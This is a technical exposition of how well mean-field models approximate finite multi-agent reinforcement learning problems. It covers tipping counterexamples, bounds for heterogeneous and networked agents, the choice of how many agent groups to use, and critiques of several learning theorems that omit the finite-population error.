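Since $\omega(1/2) = 1/2$, an infinite population that starts evenly split stays evenly split. A finite population starts with a small random imbalance, and each round of two steps multiplies that imbalance by about 8, whatever actions the agents choose. The table shows what happens to populations whose initial imbalance is one standard deviation, leaving out the randomness added in later rounds.

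| Agents | Share on left at start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 50.5% | 54% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.05% | 50.4% | 53.2% | 75.6% | 100% |
| Infinite | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Once all the agents are on the same side, they stay together permanently. A population a hundred times larger reaches that point only about one round later.

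The tipping lowers the agents' rewards. Apart from two small bonuses, the reward for action A is the share of agents on the agent's own side, and the reward for action B is the share on the other side, each divided by the larger of the two shares. Both rewards are therefore 1 when the sides are equal. One of the bonuses favours the less popular action, so the only equilibrium of the infinite game is to choose A and B with equal probability.

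When all agents are on the same side, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, so an agent that chooses by coin toss averages 1/2 per round and one that always picks A gets 1. On the million-agent path in the table, the total reward over 20 steps is about 6.6 for the agent that tosses a coin and about 9.8 for the one that always picks A. The mean-field model predicts about 10 for both.

The full proof also accounts for the fresh randomness. Yardim and colleagues show that the share on the left starts at least $1/(2\sqrt N)$ away from one half with probability at least 1/10. Given such a start, the imbalance grows at least fivefold per round with probability at least 9/10, until the population tips to one side. Using 5 instead of 8 leaves room for new random errors. They conclude that either $N$ is at least of order $2^H$, or every agent's exploitability is at least proportional to $H$. Exploitability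 cannot grow faster than linearly in $H$, because the total reward is at most $H$.

### How many agents is $2^H$?

For $H = 20$, $2^H$ is about a million, and for $H = 30$ it is about a billion. These figures give the rate with the unknown constant in front of it set to 1. The explicit constants in the proof are loose. With 1,000 agents, the proof guarantees a gain from deviating only when the game lasts more than about 105 steps, although in the table even 10,000 agents tip within six steps.

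The rate understates the error in this game. Imbalances grow eightfold every two steps, so keeping the population balanced for 20 steps would take around $8^{20}$ agents, or $10^{18}$. A population of a million agents stays balanced for about eight steps.

A slope of 8 is steep, however, because it means that when 1% of the agents switch sides, everyone's chance of going left changes by eight percentage points. A slope above 1 makes the error large only if the horizon is long enough. With a slope of 1.1 and one move per step, a million agents would typically still be within one percentage point of an even split after 20 steps.

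The finite game isn't especially hard to play, either. Yardim and colleagues remark that their proof suggests a different, unchanging policy has an average exploitability per step of at most order $\log N/H$, which is small in a long game. The natural candidate is to always pick A at the even steps, and someone who simulated a hundred agents would probably find it quickly. It is hard to find from the infinite-population model because the population there never tips to one side.

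### Discounting doesn't remove the problem

For stationary games, Yardim and colleagues change the movement rule so that agents avoid the crowded side but overreact. The majority switches sides every round and gets larger each time. The even split is now the only stationary distribution, which makes the equilibrium unique. Under the original herding rule, having everyone on the left or everyone on the right would also be stationary.

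The slope is now 3, and the proof uses growth of at least a factor of 2 per round. An agent's gain from always picking A is at least proportional to the square of the imbalance. This square starts around $1/N$ and grows fourfold every two steps, so it reaches a constant size after about $\log_2 N$ steps. By then, rewards have weight

$$\gamma^{\log_2 N} = N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)},$$

and exploitability is at least a constant times this number. The theorem covers discount factors above $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, which is exactly where the rate becomes slower than $1/\sqrt N$.

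| $\gamma$ | Exponent $\log_2(1/\gamma)$ | Factor by which $N$ must grow to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.415 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.152 | 96 |
| 0.95 | 0.074 | 12,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 6 × 10²⁰ (about $2^{69}$) |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, going from one agent to a million reduces the lower bound by only 18%.

The game in this theorem depends on $N$, because the bonus for the less popular action has to shrink exponentially as the population grows. The theorem therefore gives a game with a large error for each population size, but doesn't establish that the error in any single game falls this slowly as agents join.

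### When the agents cooperate

Yardim and colleagues prove their lower bounds for games. For cooperative problems, Gu and colleagues prove an upper bound of order $1/\sqrt N$. This bound and its later variants require $\gamma S_P < 1$, where $S_P$ is the factor by which errors can grow at each step. Above this threshold, a bound that shrinks more slowly, of order $N^{-\theta/2}$, holds, and its derivation has the same structure as the tipping argument.

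By the argument of Mondal and colleagues, the average rewards in the two models at time $t$ differ by at most about $C_1 S_P^t/\sqrt N$, for some constant $C_1$. They also never differ by more than $2M_R$, the width of the reward range. Let $T$ be the time at which $S_P^T = \sqrt N$, and use the first limit before $T$ and the second from then on. The early steps contribute at most

$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{t<T}(\gamma S_P)^t \le \frac{C_1}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{(\gamma S_P)^T}{\gamma S_P-1} = \frac{C_1\,\gamma^T}{\gamma S_P-1},$$

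and the late steps at most $2M_R\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. Both are proportional to $\gamma^T$. Since $T = \ln N/(2\ln S_P)$,

$$\gamma^T = N^{-\theta/2}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln S_P}.$$

Rounding $T$ to a whole number changes only the constants.

*Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process* similarly bounds the difference between the two models' optimal values by a constant times $M_N^{\theta'}$. $M_N$ is the worst expected distance between a distribution and a random sample of $N$ agents from it, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ in the simplest cases. The exponent $\theta'$ is the smaller of 1 and $\ln(1/\gamma)/\ln(2K_F)$, where $K_F > 1/2$ is a Lipschitz constant for an agent's next state. The bound holds even if the planner in the original problem can give each agent separate instructions. A dispatcher who assigns taxis one by one can therefore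 beat any shared rule, but the advantage over the mean-field optimum shrinks to zero at least this fast.

A cooperative version of the tipping game shows that the error can actually shrink this slowly. Each agent starts on the left or right by coin toss. At each step, every agent moves to the left with probability $1/2 + 2(x-1/2)$, cut off at 0 and 1, and receives a penalty of $|x-1/2|$. The mean-field value is 0, because an infinite population stays balanced. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value is about −3.6 for a hundred agents and −1.8 for a million, and the worst possible value is −5. The error therefore only halves when the number of agents grows ten thousandfold. Replacing $S_P$ with the true growth factor of 2 gives $\theta = 0.152$, which predicts almost exactly this halving.

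The example also shows concretely what the Hölder exponent in *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise* means. The mean-field value is 0 at an even split and is lower by an amount proportional to $\delta^\theta$ at an imbalance of $\delta$. A random imbalance of order $1/\sqrt N$ therefore lowers the value by about $N^{-\theta/2}$.

This example involves no decisions, so the error is in the predicted value, not the policy. That distinction is more useful to a planner than to the players in the six-state game, whose policies depend only on their own state and the time. A planner who has solved the Bellman equation for every distribution can observe that the population has moved away from the even split and look up the right decision rule, whereas a schedule computed only for the even split would still have agents choose by coin toss.

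Mathematicians have also proved lower bounds on the error for cooperative control in continuous time, but these concern the power of $N$ at which the error shrinks over a fixed horizon. Munoz (2026), in *The optimal rate of convergence in mean field control*, studies agents that steer through a $d$-dimensional space under independent noise. The costs are Lipschitz in the distribution of agents, where the distance between two distributions is the minimum average distance the agents must move to turn one into the other.

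For $d \ge 3$, the best rate that holds for all such problems is $N^{-1/d}$, because $N$ points can't cover a $d$-dimensional space more finely than that. Halving the error takes eight times as many agents in three dimensions and 64 times as many in six. In one dimension, agents placed at random represent a distribution with error $N^{-1/2}$, and evenly spaced agents with error $N^{-1}$. Cooperating agents can space themselves out, but holding their positions against the noise takes effort. Munoz proves that the best rate they can achieve is $N^{-4/7}$, which lies between these two.

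*Finite state N-agent and mean field control problems* (Cecchin, 2020) proves a better rate of $1/\sqrt N$ for finitely many local states, over a finite horizon and without assuming convexity. *Sharp convergence rates for mean field control* (Cardaliaguet, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) obtains $1/N$ for continuous positions and smooth costs, in regions where the value function is well behaved. The taxi town's error of $1.8/N$ shrinks at the same rate. None of these results establishes how fast the constants must grow with the horizon, which the tipping games show.

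### Which problems escape

Yardim and colleagues present their lower bounds as worst cases, not as a reason to discard mean-field games. The exponential growth does not occur if the population dynamics are non-expansive ($L \le 1$), and the result is better still if they are contractive ($L < 1$). The first condition holds, for example, when an agent's transitions do not depend on the population. Many papers on finite-horizon games make this assumption, under which agents affect one another only through rewards.

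Transitions in the taxi town depend on the population, but small deviations in the central share $m$ never grow under a policy that only moves taxis out of the centre. If each central taxi sets off with probability $p$ and all other taxis stay put, a small deviation is multiplied by $1-p(1-m)$ at the next step, which is between 0 and 1. If instead every taxi sets off at every step, the multiplier is $2m-1.5$, which is close to −1.5 when the centre is nearly empty. Deviations there grow and change sign, as in the stationary counterexample. The same town can therefore be stable under one policy and unstable under another, whereas the theorem for stationary games requires stability under all policies.

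Some guarantees depend on the assumption that amplification is limited. Li and colleagues prove an exploitability bound for their diffusion method that grows only like $H^2$, but it also contains an exponential factor, which a separate assumption keeps bounded. Anyone relying on such a bound should check that assumption first, for example by simulating the same policy from two slightly different distributions and measuring whether the difference grows.

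Even when the approximation is accurate, the mean-field game may be hard to solve. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary $N$-player game. This holds even for two-step games whose transitions do not depend on the population, where errors cannot build up. It also holds when rewards are linear in the distribution, if the required accuracy is part of the input. In stationary games, even finding a distribution that a given policy keeps constant is PPAD-complete. The proof builds a game with one state for each gate of a circuit, so that any stable distribution encodes a solution to the circuit. Efficient algorithms therefore need further structure, such as contraction or monotone rewards, which typically make a state less attractive as it gets more crowded.

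## What happens when agents differ or interact with only some of the others?

The error bounds so far assume agents are interchangeable. If agents have different rewards or different neighbours, a single distribution can omit information that affects the value, and the resulting error can stay the same size as the number of agents grows.

### Two kinds of taxi

Suppose a fleet is half vans and half small cars. A van earns 1 per time step at the airport, where passengers have luggage, and 0.2 in the centre. A small car earns 1 in the centre and 0.2 at the airport. With half of the fleet at each place, the average reward is 1 if all the vans are at the airport and 0.2 if all the small cars are there.

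The pooled distribution of locations is the same in both cases, so a model with one "average" taxi, which earns 0.6 at either place, is wrong by 0.4 both times. If the taxis stay put and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is wrong by 4 out of a maximum of 10. The error is the same for ten taxis and for ten million. The model is also useless for planning, because it gives every distribution the same reward.

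The obvious remedy is to count vans and small cars separately. A taxi's type can be part of its local state, like its battery level, which makes the taxis interchangeable again. But this also divides the fleet into smaller groups, which are less predictable.

### One distribution for each class

Mondal and colleagues work out the mean-field approximation error for $K$ classes of identical agents, with $N_k$ agents in class $k$. The size of the error depends on how the classes influence the other agents.

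In the milder case, rewards and transitions depend smoothly on the joint distribution of states and classes, such as the fraction of the whole fleet that consists of vans at the airport. Class $k$ has a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt{N_k}$, but it makes up only a fraction $N_k/N$ of the population. The error bound is therefore proportional to

$$\sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_k}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sqrt{N_k},$$

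which equals $\sqrt{K/N}$ if the classes have equal sizes. This is the ordinary bound with $K$ times as many local states and actions.

In the harsher case, rewards and transitions depend on the distribution within each class, such as the fraction of vans that are at the airport. A small class can then matter as much as a large one, so the weights $N_k/N$ disappear and the bound is proportional to $\sum_k 1/\sqrt{N_k}$. For 1,000 agents, the two sums are as follows, before multiplying by the constants in the theorems:

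| Equal classes | Agents in each | Joint distribution | Distribution within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.224 | 11.2 |

With 50 classes, the second bound is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1. Its condition on the discount factor also becomes stricter as classes are added. Even for policies that ignore the distribution, $\gamma(1+2KL_P)$ must be below 1, where $L_P$ now measures how strongly transitions depend on the within-class distributions. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this requires $L_P < 0.028$ with two classes and $L_P < 0.0011$ with 50.

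The harsher case can produce a real error as well as a loose bound. Suppose 1,000 taxis depend on ten breakdown trucks, and each truck tosses a fair coin to decide whether to wait in the north or the south. Every taxi incurs a penalty of $|q - 1/2|$, where $q$ is the fraction of trucks in the north. The mean-field model predicts an even split and no penalty, but with ten trucks the average penalty is 0.123, the same as for the ten agents and two servers earlier. Adding a million taxis doesn't change this, because there are still only ten trucks.

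Mondal and colleagues also consider agents that respond only to the pooled distribution of the whole population. Part of the error bound then returns to $1/\sqrt N$. The rest still depends on the class sizes, because each class has its own rewards and transitions. In the example of the vans and small cars, no taxi's earnings depend on the other taxis, but the average reward depends on which type is where.

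These bounds take the size of each class as known. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) instead studies long-run behaviour when the agents' types are random. For example, a fleet of 100 taxis drawn at random from a population that is half vans will often have 45 or 55 vans. To bound the long-run error for identical agents, it is enough that deviations from the mean-field equilibrium die out exponentially fast. With random types, the equilibrium must also be Lipschitz in the mix of types, since otherwise a few extra vans could change it a lot.

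### One mean action for each type

Mean-field Q-learning can be changed similarly, by giving each agent one mean action per type of neighbour. In the stranded-taxi example where only neighbour A was near enough to help, the mean actions determine whether help arrives if "near" and "far" neighbours are treated as separate types.

*Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* measures the benefit of using a separate mean action for each type of agent by how far individual actions lie from the mean that replaces them. Suppose half the neighbours always stop and the other half never do. Their pooled mean action is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and each individual action is 0.71 away from it. With a separate mean for each half, the distance is zero.

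The method starts from a weaker assumption than the pairwise one. It splits the neighbours into small teams with one agent of each type, and writes the Q-function as an average over these teams. A team's contribution can depend on what its members do together, but the mean actions don't show which agents were in the same team. Suppose each taxi is paired with its own truck, and a pair is worth 1 if both go to the airport and 0 otherwise. If half of the taxis and half of the trucks go, the average is 1/2 when each taxi that goes is joined by its truck, and 0 when none is. The mean actions are the same in both cases, so any function of them is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of the cases.

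According to the paper, the only drawback of using more types is extra computation. This seems to contradict the bounds for small classes, but the method uses the actual average of a finite group, so it never replaces twenty agents with infinitely many. The number of possible combinations of averages does grow with the number of types. For 100 neighbours with two actions each, there are 101 with one type, 2,601 with two types of equal size, and $2^{100}$ with a separate type for every neighbour, which is the original problem again. The learner also needs more data as types are added, because it encounters each combination less often.

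When the agents' types are not known in advance, the algorithm uses K-means clustering to group agents by their recent actions. Agents in the same group behave alike but may not have the same goals.

In one experiment, four teams of 72 agents fought each other, and each team got a slightly higher reward for killing agents from one particular opposing team. The multi-type method won about 60% of 1,000 games against independent Q-learning and the two original mean-field methods. That is a large share for one of four teams, but each method controlled a team with a different reward function, so the win rate can't be attributed to the extra averages alone.

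### When each agent has its own neighbours

Even identical agents may not be interchangeable if they occupy different positions in a network. Congestion at a road junction depends mainly on the junctions next to it, so swapping two distant junctions changes the congestion even if their traffic lights are the same.

Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a network with weights $W(i,j)$, which give the influence of agent $j$ on agent $i$. The weights on everyone who influences agent $i$ add up to 1, so each agent sees its own distribution of states:

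$$\mu^i(s) = \sum_j W(i,j)\,\mathbf{1}[s_j = s].$$

The standard mean-field model ignores these weights and uses one distribution for everyone. This works for rewards that are affine in the distribution an agent sees, such as

$$r = f(s_i,a_i) + \sum_s c(s)\,\mu^i(s).$$

A similar term for actions is also allowed. Averaging the last term over all agents and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\frac1N\sum_i\sum_j W(i,j)\,c(s_j) = \frac1N\sum_j c(s_j)\sum_i W(i,j) = \frac1N\sum_j c(s_j).$$

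The result depends only on the distribution of the whole population, so the network drops out. Individual agents may still earn quite different amounts.

The last equality requires $\sum_i W(i,j) = 1$ for every $j$, so each agent must exert the same total influence. A matrix whose rows and columns all add up to 1 is called doubly stochastic. A star network in which 999 agents watch only one central agent violates this condition, because the central agent's total influence is 999, and its state largely determines the average reward. Under the stated conditions, Mondal and colleagues obtain an error bound of order $1/\sqrt N$, with nearly the same constants as for uniform interaction.

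"Affine" here also requires the coefficients $c(s)$ to be the same whatever the agent's own state. The taxi town doesn't meet this requirement, even though its rewards are straight-line functions of the central share $m$, because a taxi in the centre earns $1-m$ while one in the outskirts earns 0.2 whatever $m$ is.

To see what goes wrong, suppose the taxis are paired, each competes only with its partner, and half the fleet is in the centre. The weights are doubly stochastic because every taxi influences exactly one other.

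| Arrangement | Central taxis earn | Other taxis earn | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner in each district | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Both partners in the same district | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Mean-field model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

The mean-field model is wrong by 0.25 in both arrangements, for any number of pairs.

The theorem also has a problem with transitions. As stated, it allows an agent's transition probabilities to depend on its neighbours in any Lipschitz way, but the proof inserts the distribution of the whole population into these probabilities, and the result can fail without that step.

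For a counterexample, suppose that agents again come in pairs and that each agent moves to the left with probability $m^2$, where $m$ is now the share of its neighbours on the left. Since each agent has one neighbour, $m$ is 0 or 1 and partners swap places. If half of the agents start on the left, half are always there. The mean-field model evaluates $m^2$ at $m = 1/2$ and predicts that only a quarter are on the left after one step. With a reward of 1 on the left, 0 on the right and $\gamma = 0.1$, the true value is 0.556 and the mean-field value is 0.526. Every condition of the theorem holds, yet the error doesn't shrink as pairs are added. The proof does work if transitions and policies ignore the other agents or respond to the population as a whole.

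Mondal and colleagues' example is the firm model from earlier, with the average quality of a firm's neighbours replacing the overall average. Rewards are affine, but a firm's chance of improving also depends on its neighbours, so the proof doesn't cover the example. In simulations with five neighbours per firm, the error still fell as firms were added.

It also fell when they made the reward slightly nonlinear by raising the neighbours' average quality to the power 1.1 or 1.2. These curves are nearly straight, so the test is weak. If neighbours' qualities were independent and spread evenly over the ten levels, an exponent of 1.1 would cause an error of only about 0.01 per step, compared with a reward of about 2.

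### Sparse networks and graphons

In a sparse network, the number of neighbours can matter more than the number of agents. Take the two servers and the imbalance penalty again, but let each agent's penalty depend only on how its neighbours split. The mean-field model still predicts no penalty, while the true average is as follows:

| Neighbours per agent | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
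| 4 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.040 |

These figures are the same in a network of a thousand agents and one of a billion. The law of large numbers helps only if each agent has many neighbours, or if the errors cancel when we average over agents, as they do with affine rewards.

For dense networks, a graphon can preserve the pattern of interaction as the number of agents goes to infinity. Each agent gets a label between 0 and 1, and the graphon is a function $W(u,v)$ that gives how strongly agents with labels $u$ and $v$ interact. If the labels are positions along a road, for example, $W(u,v) = 1-|u-v|$ makes nearby agents interact more strongly. Each label has its own distribution of states, and an agent responds to an average of these distributions, weighted by interaction strength.

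A computer can't store infinitely many distributions, so the labels have to be divided into blocks. *Graphon Mean-Field Control for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the error from using $M$ equal blocks. If the graphon, the transitions and the policies are Lipschitz, each time step adds an error of order $1/M$ to the distributions. Earlier errors grow by a factor of up to $1+L_P$ per step, much as sampling errors do in the basic proof. The error from using blocks adds to the error from having finitely many agents. Mondal and colleagues see the need for blocks as a limitation of graphons, which their affine model avoids.

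Graphons don't help when the network is sparse. If every agent has four neighbours, only about $4/N$ of the possible links exist, so the ordinary graphon limit is zero everywhere. Agents in the limiting model don't interact at all, although every real agent still has four neighbours.

### Agents that are almost alike

Real agents rarely fall into a few exact classes or follow a smooth graphon. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from an arbitrary game with $N$ players and build a symmetric one from it. They average each agent's rewards and transition probabilities over all ways of relabelling the others, then average the results over the agents. Two numbers measure how much this changes the game:

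- $\alpha$ is the largest difference between any agent's transition probabilities and the averaged ones.
- $\beta$ is the largest difference between any agent's reward and the averaged one.

In the example with vans and small cars, $\beta$ is 0.4. If every agent follows the equilibrium policy of the averaged mean-field game for $H$ steps, no agent can gain more by deviating than a constant times

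$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1-L^H}{1-L} + \alpha H^2\,\frac{1-L^H}{1-L} + \beta H,$$

where the first term, including the constant $L$, is the earlier bound for identical agents. The other two measure heterogeneity and don't shrink as $N$ grows.

Differences in transitions loosen this bound much more than differences in rewards. A slightly wrong transition probability shifts the population at every step, and these shifts accumulate as sampling errors do, whereas a wrong reward affects only the step at which the agent receives it. For $L = 1$ and $H = 20$, setting $\beta = 0.01$ adds 0.2 to the bound, ignoring constants, while setting $\alpha = 0.01$ adds 80. No agent can earn more than 20 in total, so a 1% difference in transitions makes the bound uninformative.

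The constant $L$ stays bounded only if no agent is dominant, meaning that each agent's influence on any other is at most of order $1/N$. The central agent in a star network violates this condition, and so does each of the ten breakdown trucks.

In experiments, approximate symmetry was more useful than the bound suggests. Yardim and He simulated an epidemic over 20 time steps in which 1,000 agents had different infection risks, recovery rates and attitudes to isolation, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both around 0.1. Learning one shared policy led quickly to low exploitability, whereas learning a separate policy for each agent had trouble converging. In a game with 1,000 taxis, the shared policy also did better than policies that received each taxi's identity as an input. Ignoring the differences between agents introduces a bias, but it also lets the learner pool data from all of them, which apparently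 mattered more here.

### How many groups to use

There is a trade-off between putting all agents in one group and giving each agent its own group. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (Cont and Hu, 2025) analyses it by replacing the original game in two steps. The first step divides the players into groups and gives everyone in a group the same averaged rewards and transitions. The number of players is still finite, so any error from this step is due to heterogeneity. The second step lets the number of players in each group go to infinity, which adds the finite-size error.

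Their main example has firms that buy raw material at different prices. Suppose half of the firms pay 0.1 more per unit than the others. A model with one representative firm that pays the average price gets every firm's price wrong by 0.05. If a firm buys the maximum of ten units in each of ten periods, its total cost is wrong by 5. The bound on the gain from deviating doubles this to 10, because the costs of the firm's current policy and of the alternative can both be wrong. These errors don't depend on the number of firms.

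Using two groups removes the heterogeneity error but multiplies the finite-size bound by about $\sqrt{1/2}+\sqrt{1/2} \approx 1.41$. Two groups therefore give the better guarantee once there are enough firms. The threshold Cont and Hu derive for the number of firms is inversely proportional to the square of the price difference, so halving the difference quadruples the threshold.

When agents differ continuously, no finite number of groups removes the heterogeneity error. Suppose each agent's reward depends on a parameter uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the planner divides this range into $K$ equal intervals. The standard deviation within each interval is $1/(\sqrt{12}\,K)$, or about $0.29/K$, and the heterogeneity error is proportional to it. Cont and Hu state that the error falls from $1/12$ to $1/(12K^2)$, but these are variances and their bound uses the standard deviation,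 so using two groups halves the heterogeneity error rather than quartering it.

The finite-size error is of order $\sqrt{K/N}$ if agents respond to the pooled population. With 1,000 agents and both multiplying constants set to 1, the total is smallest for an intermediate number of groups:

| Groups | Finite-size error | Heterogeneity error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.289 | 0.320 |
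| 2 | 0.045 | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.129 |
| 50 | 0.224 | 0.006 | 0.229 |

The best $K$ balances the two errors and grows like $N^{1/3}$, the same rate that Cont and Hu report. The total error then shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many agents, compared with four times when all agents are identical.

When the number of groups is fixed and the population is large, the best grouping minimises the variance within groups, which is the objective of K-means clustering. For smaller populations, Cont and Hu choose the groups and their number together by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

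Cont and Hu's guarantee is weaker than Yardim and He's in one respect, because it limits the average gain from deviating, not the largest. One unusual firm among a thousand barely affects the average, even if its group's policy suits it very badly. Differences in transition probabilities are a greater concern, because Cont and Hu sum them over all agents without dividing by $N$. If each of 1,000 agents has transition probabilities that differ from its group's by 0.001, the sum is 1. If the differences stay the same size, this part of the bound grows as agents are added.

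## Why do some guarantees leave the approximation error out?

Some theorems about learning with many agents give a bound on the suboptimality gap that doesn't grow with the population, but include no term for the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues criticise two papers for this: *Pessimism Meets Invariance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) and *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Both papers replace the original problem with a mean-field MDP, but according to Zhang and colleagues, neither analyses how far its action-values are from the original ones.

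### Where the learning theorems fit

These theorems compare a learned policy $\hat\pi$ with the best policy in the mean-field model. Let $V_N^*$ and $V_{\mathrm{MF}}^*$ be the optimal values in the original problem and the mean-field model. Then

$$V_N^* - V_N(\hat\pi) = \big[V_N^* - V_{\mathrm{MF}}^*\big] + \big[V_{\mathrm{MF}}^* - V_{\mathrm{MF}}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[V_{\mathrm{MF}}(\hat\pi) - V_N(\hat\pi)\big].$$

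The earlier split evaluated the original problem's best policy in both models. This one uses each model's own best policy, so the middle bracket is exactly the learning gap that the theorems bound. The first bracket is the difference between the two models' optimal values, and the last is the approximation error of the learned policy.

The total loss can be large even when the learning gap is small. Suppose agents receive new jobs at every step. The planner can have all of them use a slow server, for a reward of 0.7, or have each agent pick the first of two fast servers with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. The fast servers give a reward of $1 - 10|\mu - 1/2|$, where $\mu$ is the share of jobs on the first. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the mean-field value is 10 for $p = 1/2$ and 7 for the slow server. A learner that settles on $p = 0.501$ has a mean-field value of 9.9, so its learning gap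 is 0.1.

| Agents | Difference between optima | Learning gap | Error of learned policy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.0 | 0.1 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| 100 | −3.0 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | −1.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

With ten agents, the slow server is still worth 7, but the learned policy is worth −2.3, so the loss is 9.3. More training would move $p$ to 0.5 and close the learning gap, but it would not reduce the loss. With a thousand agents, the outer brackets nearly cancel because tossing coins is then the best choice in the original problem too.

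### One action for the whole population

*Breaking the Curse of Many Agents* came out a year before the two papers that Zhang and colleagues criticise, and it makes the same kind of argument. It presents the exact grouping result described earlier, for $N$ agents whose central controller takes one action for all of them, and then lets $N$ go to infinity. Its algorithm and main theorem concern the resulting mean-field MDP.

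The algorithm, mean-field fitted Q-iteration, learns from $n$ recorded transitions. Each record holds an action, a reward and the states of $m$ agents before and after. The algorithm computes a long list of features for each agent, possibly an infinite one, and averages the lists. This average, called a kernel mean embedding, stands for the distribution. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. For each record, add the reward to $\gamma$ times the highest current Q-value at the next distribution.
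2. Fit a smooth function of the embedding to these targets.

After $\kappa$ rounds, the controller takes whichever action has the highest estimated value. The theorem bounds the average difference between $Q^*$ and the Q-function of this policy by

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\Phi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(C\,\Xi + \psi) + \frac{4\gamma^{\kappa+1}Q_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\Xi$ is the statistical error and $C$ is a constant. The term $\psi$ measures how badly the chosen family of functions fits the targets, and $\Phi$ measures how far the training data differ from the situations that matter. The last term comes from stopping after finitely many rounds. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it falls below a thousandth of $Q_{\max}$, the largest possible Q-value, after a hundred rounds.

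None of these terms measures the gap between a finite population and an infinite one. The $m$ in $\Xi$ is the number of agents sampled independently from an infinite population. The bound improves as $m$ grows, which the paper calls a "blessing of many agents", because a larger sample gives the controller a more accurate estimate of the distribution. The improvement is slow, since even under the most favourable smoothness assumptions, halving this part of the error takes about 32 times as many observed agents. Sample size and population size are easy to confuse here because the paper uses $N$ for the population at the start and for the sample later on.

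However, the omission is easier to repair here than the criticism implies. The paper's definition of a mean-field MDP allows the next distribution to be random, so the exact grouped problem with $N$ agents is a special case of it. A controller that sees all $N$ agents knows their distribution exactly. If the theorem's assumptions hold for the grouped problem, the theorem bounds the loss in the original problem, and both outer brackets are zero because there is only one model. The paper doesn't make this argument or examine whether constants such as $\Phi$ stay moderate for a finite population.

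This repair works because the controller chooses one action for all agents. If each agent had its own action, the algorithm would have to find the best of exponentially many joint actions in every round, which the paper describes as a limitation.

### Mean-field PPO

Li and colleagues start with an $N$-agent Markov decision process (MDP). Their stated goal is to find its best policy among those in which all agents draw their actions independently from one shared rule. They then introduce a mean-field MDP as the limit of this problem. They describe a "step-to-step correspondence" between the two problems but don't bound the difference in value.

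Their algorithm adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. Its actor, which scores actions, and its critic are both deep sets. These networks encode each agent separately, add or average the codes, and process only the result. In each iteration, the algorithm fits the critic to the current policy, then makes high-valued actions more likely while penalising large departures from that policy. After $K$ iterations, the best policy so far is within order $1/\sqrt K$ of the mean-field optimum, averaged over the situations that the optimal mean-field policy visits.

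To reach this rate, the learner must observe on the order of $K^3$ agents, again sampled independently from the mean-field distribution. A hundred iterations require about a million agents, ignoring constants. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations and 64 times as many agents. The proof also contains an error of order $1/\sqrt m$ for $m$ observed agents. This error has the same form as the approximation bounds for finite populations, but it measures how well a sample represents the infinite population while the networks are being trained.

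There is also a mismatch that a larger population doesn't remove. An action in this mean-field MDP is a single map from local states to actions, shared by all agents. The policy may pick the map at random, but agents in the same local state still take the same action. Taken literally, this definition sends all jobs to one server in the two-server problem with the imbalance penalty, so the penalty is always 0.5. In the original problem, if a hundred agents each toss their own coin, the penalty is only 0.04. The difference between the optima is 0.46, and it approaches 0.5 as agents are added. Using decision rules as actions would remove the mismatch.

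Li and colleagues also ran experiments on cooperative navigation, in which $N$ agents try to cover $N$ landmarks. With 6, 15, 30 and 200 agents, versions with a deep-sets critic learned faster or got higher rewards than versions with other critics. These runs are good evidence that permutation-invariant networks help in the original problem, where they took place. They don't test the theorem, because the agents could act differently from one another, and with 15 or more agents Li and colleagues switched to a different learning algorithm that learned faster.

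### Learning from records, with pessimism

Chen and colleagues study offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. This suits problems such as social policy, where experiments on people may be unethical. But an action with few records may look good by luck.

Their algorithm, SAFARI, works backwards from the last of $H$ time steps. At each step $h$, it estimates Q-values by kernel regression on the embedding, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$ that is larger where records are sparse, and chooses the action with the highest remaining value. With high probability, the loss from a starting situation $\omega$ satisfies

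$$V^{\pi^*}(\omega) - V^{\hat\pi}(\omega) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h].$$

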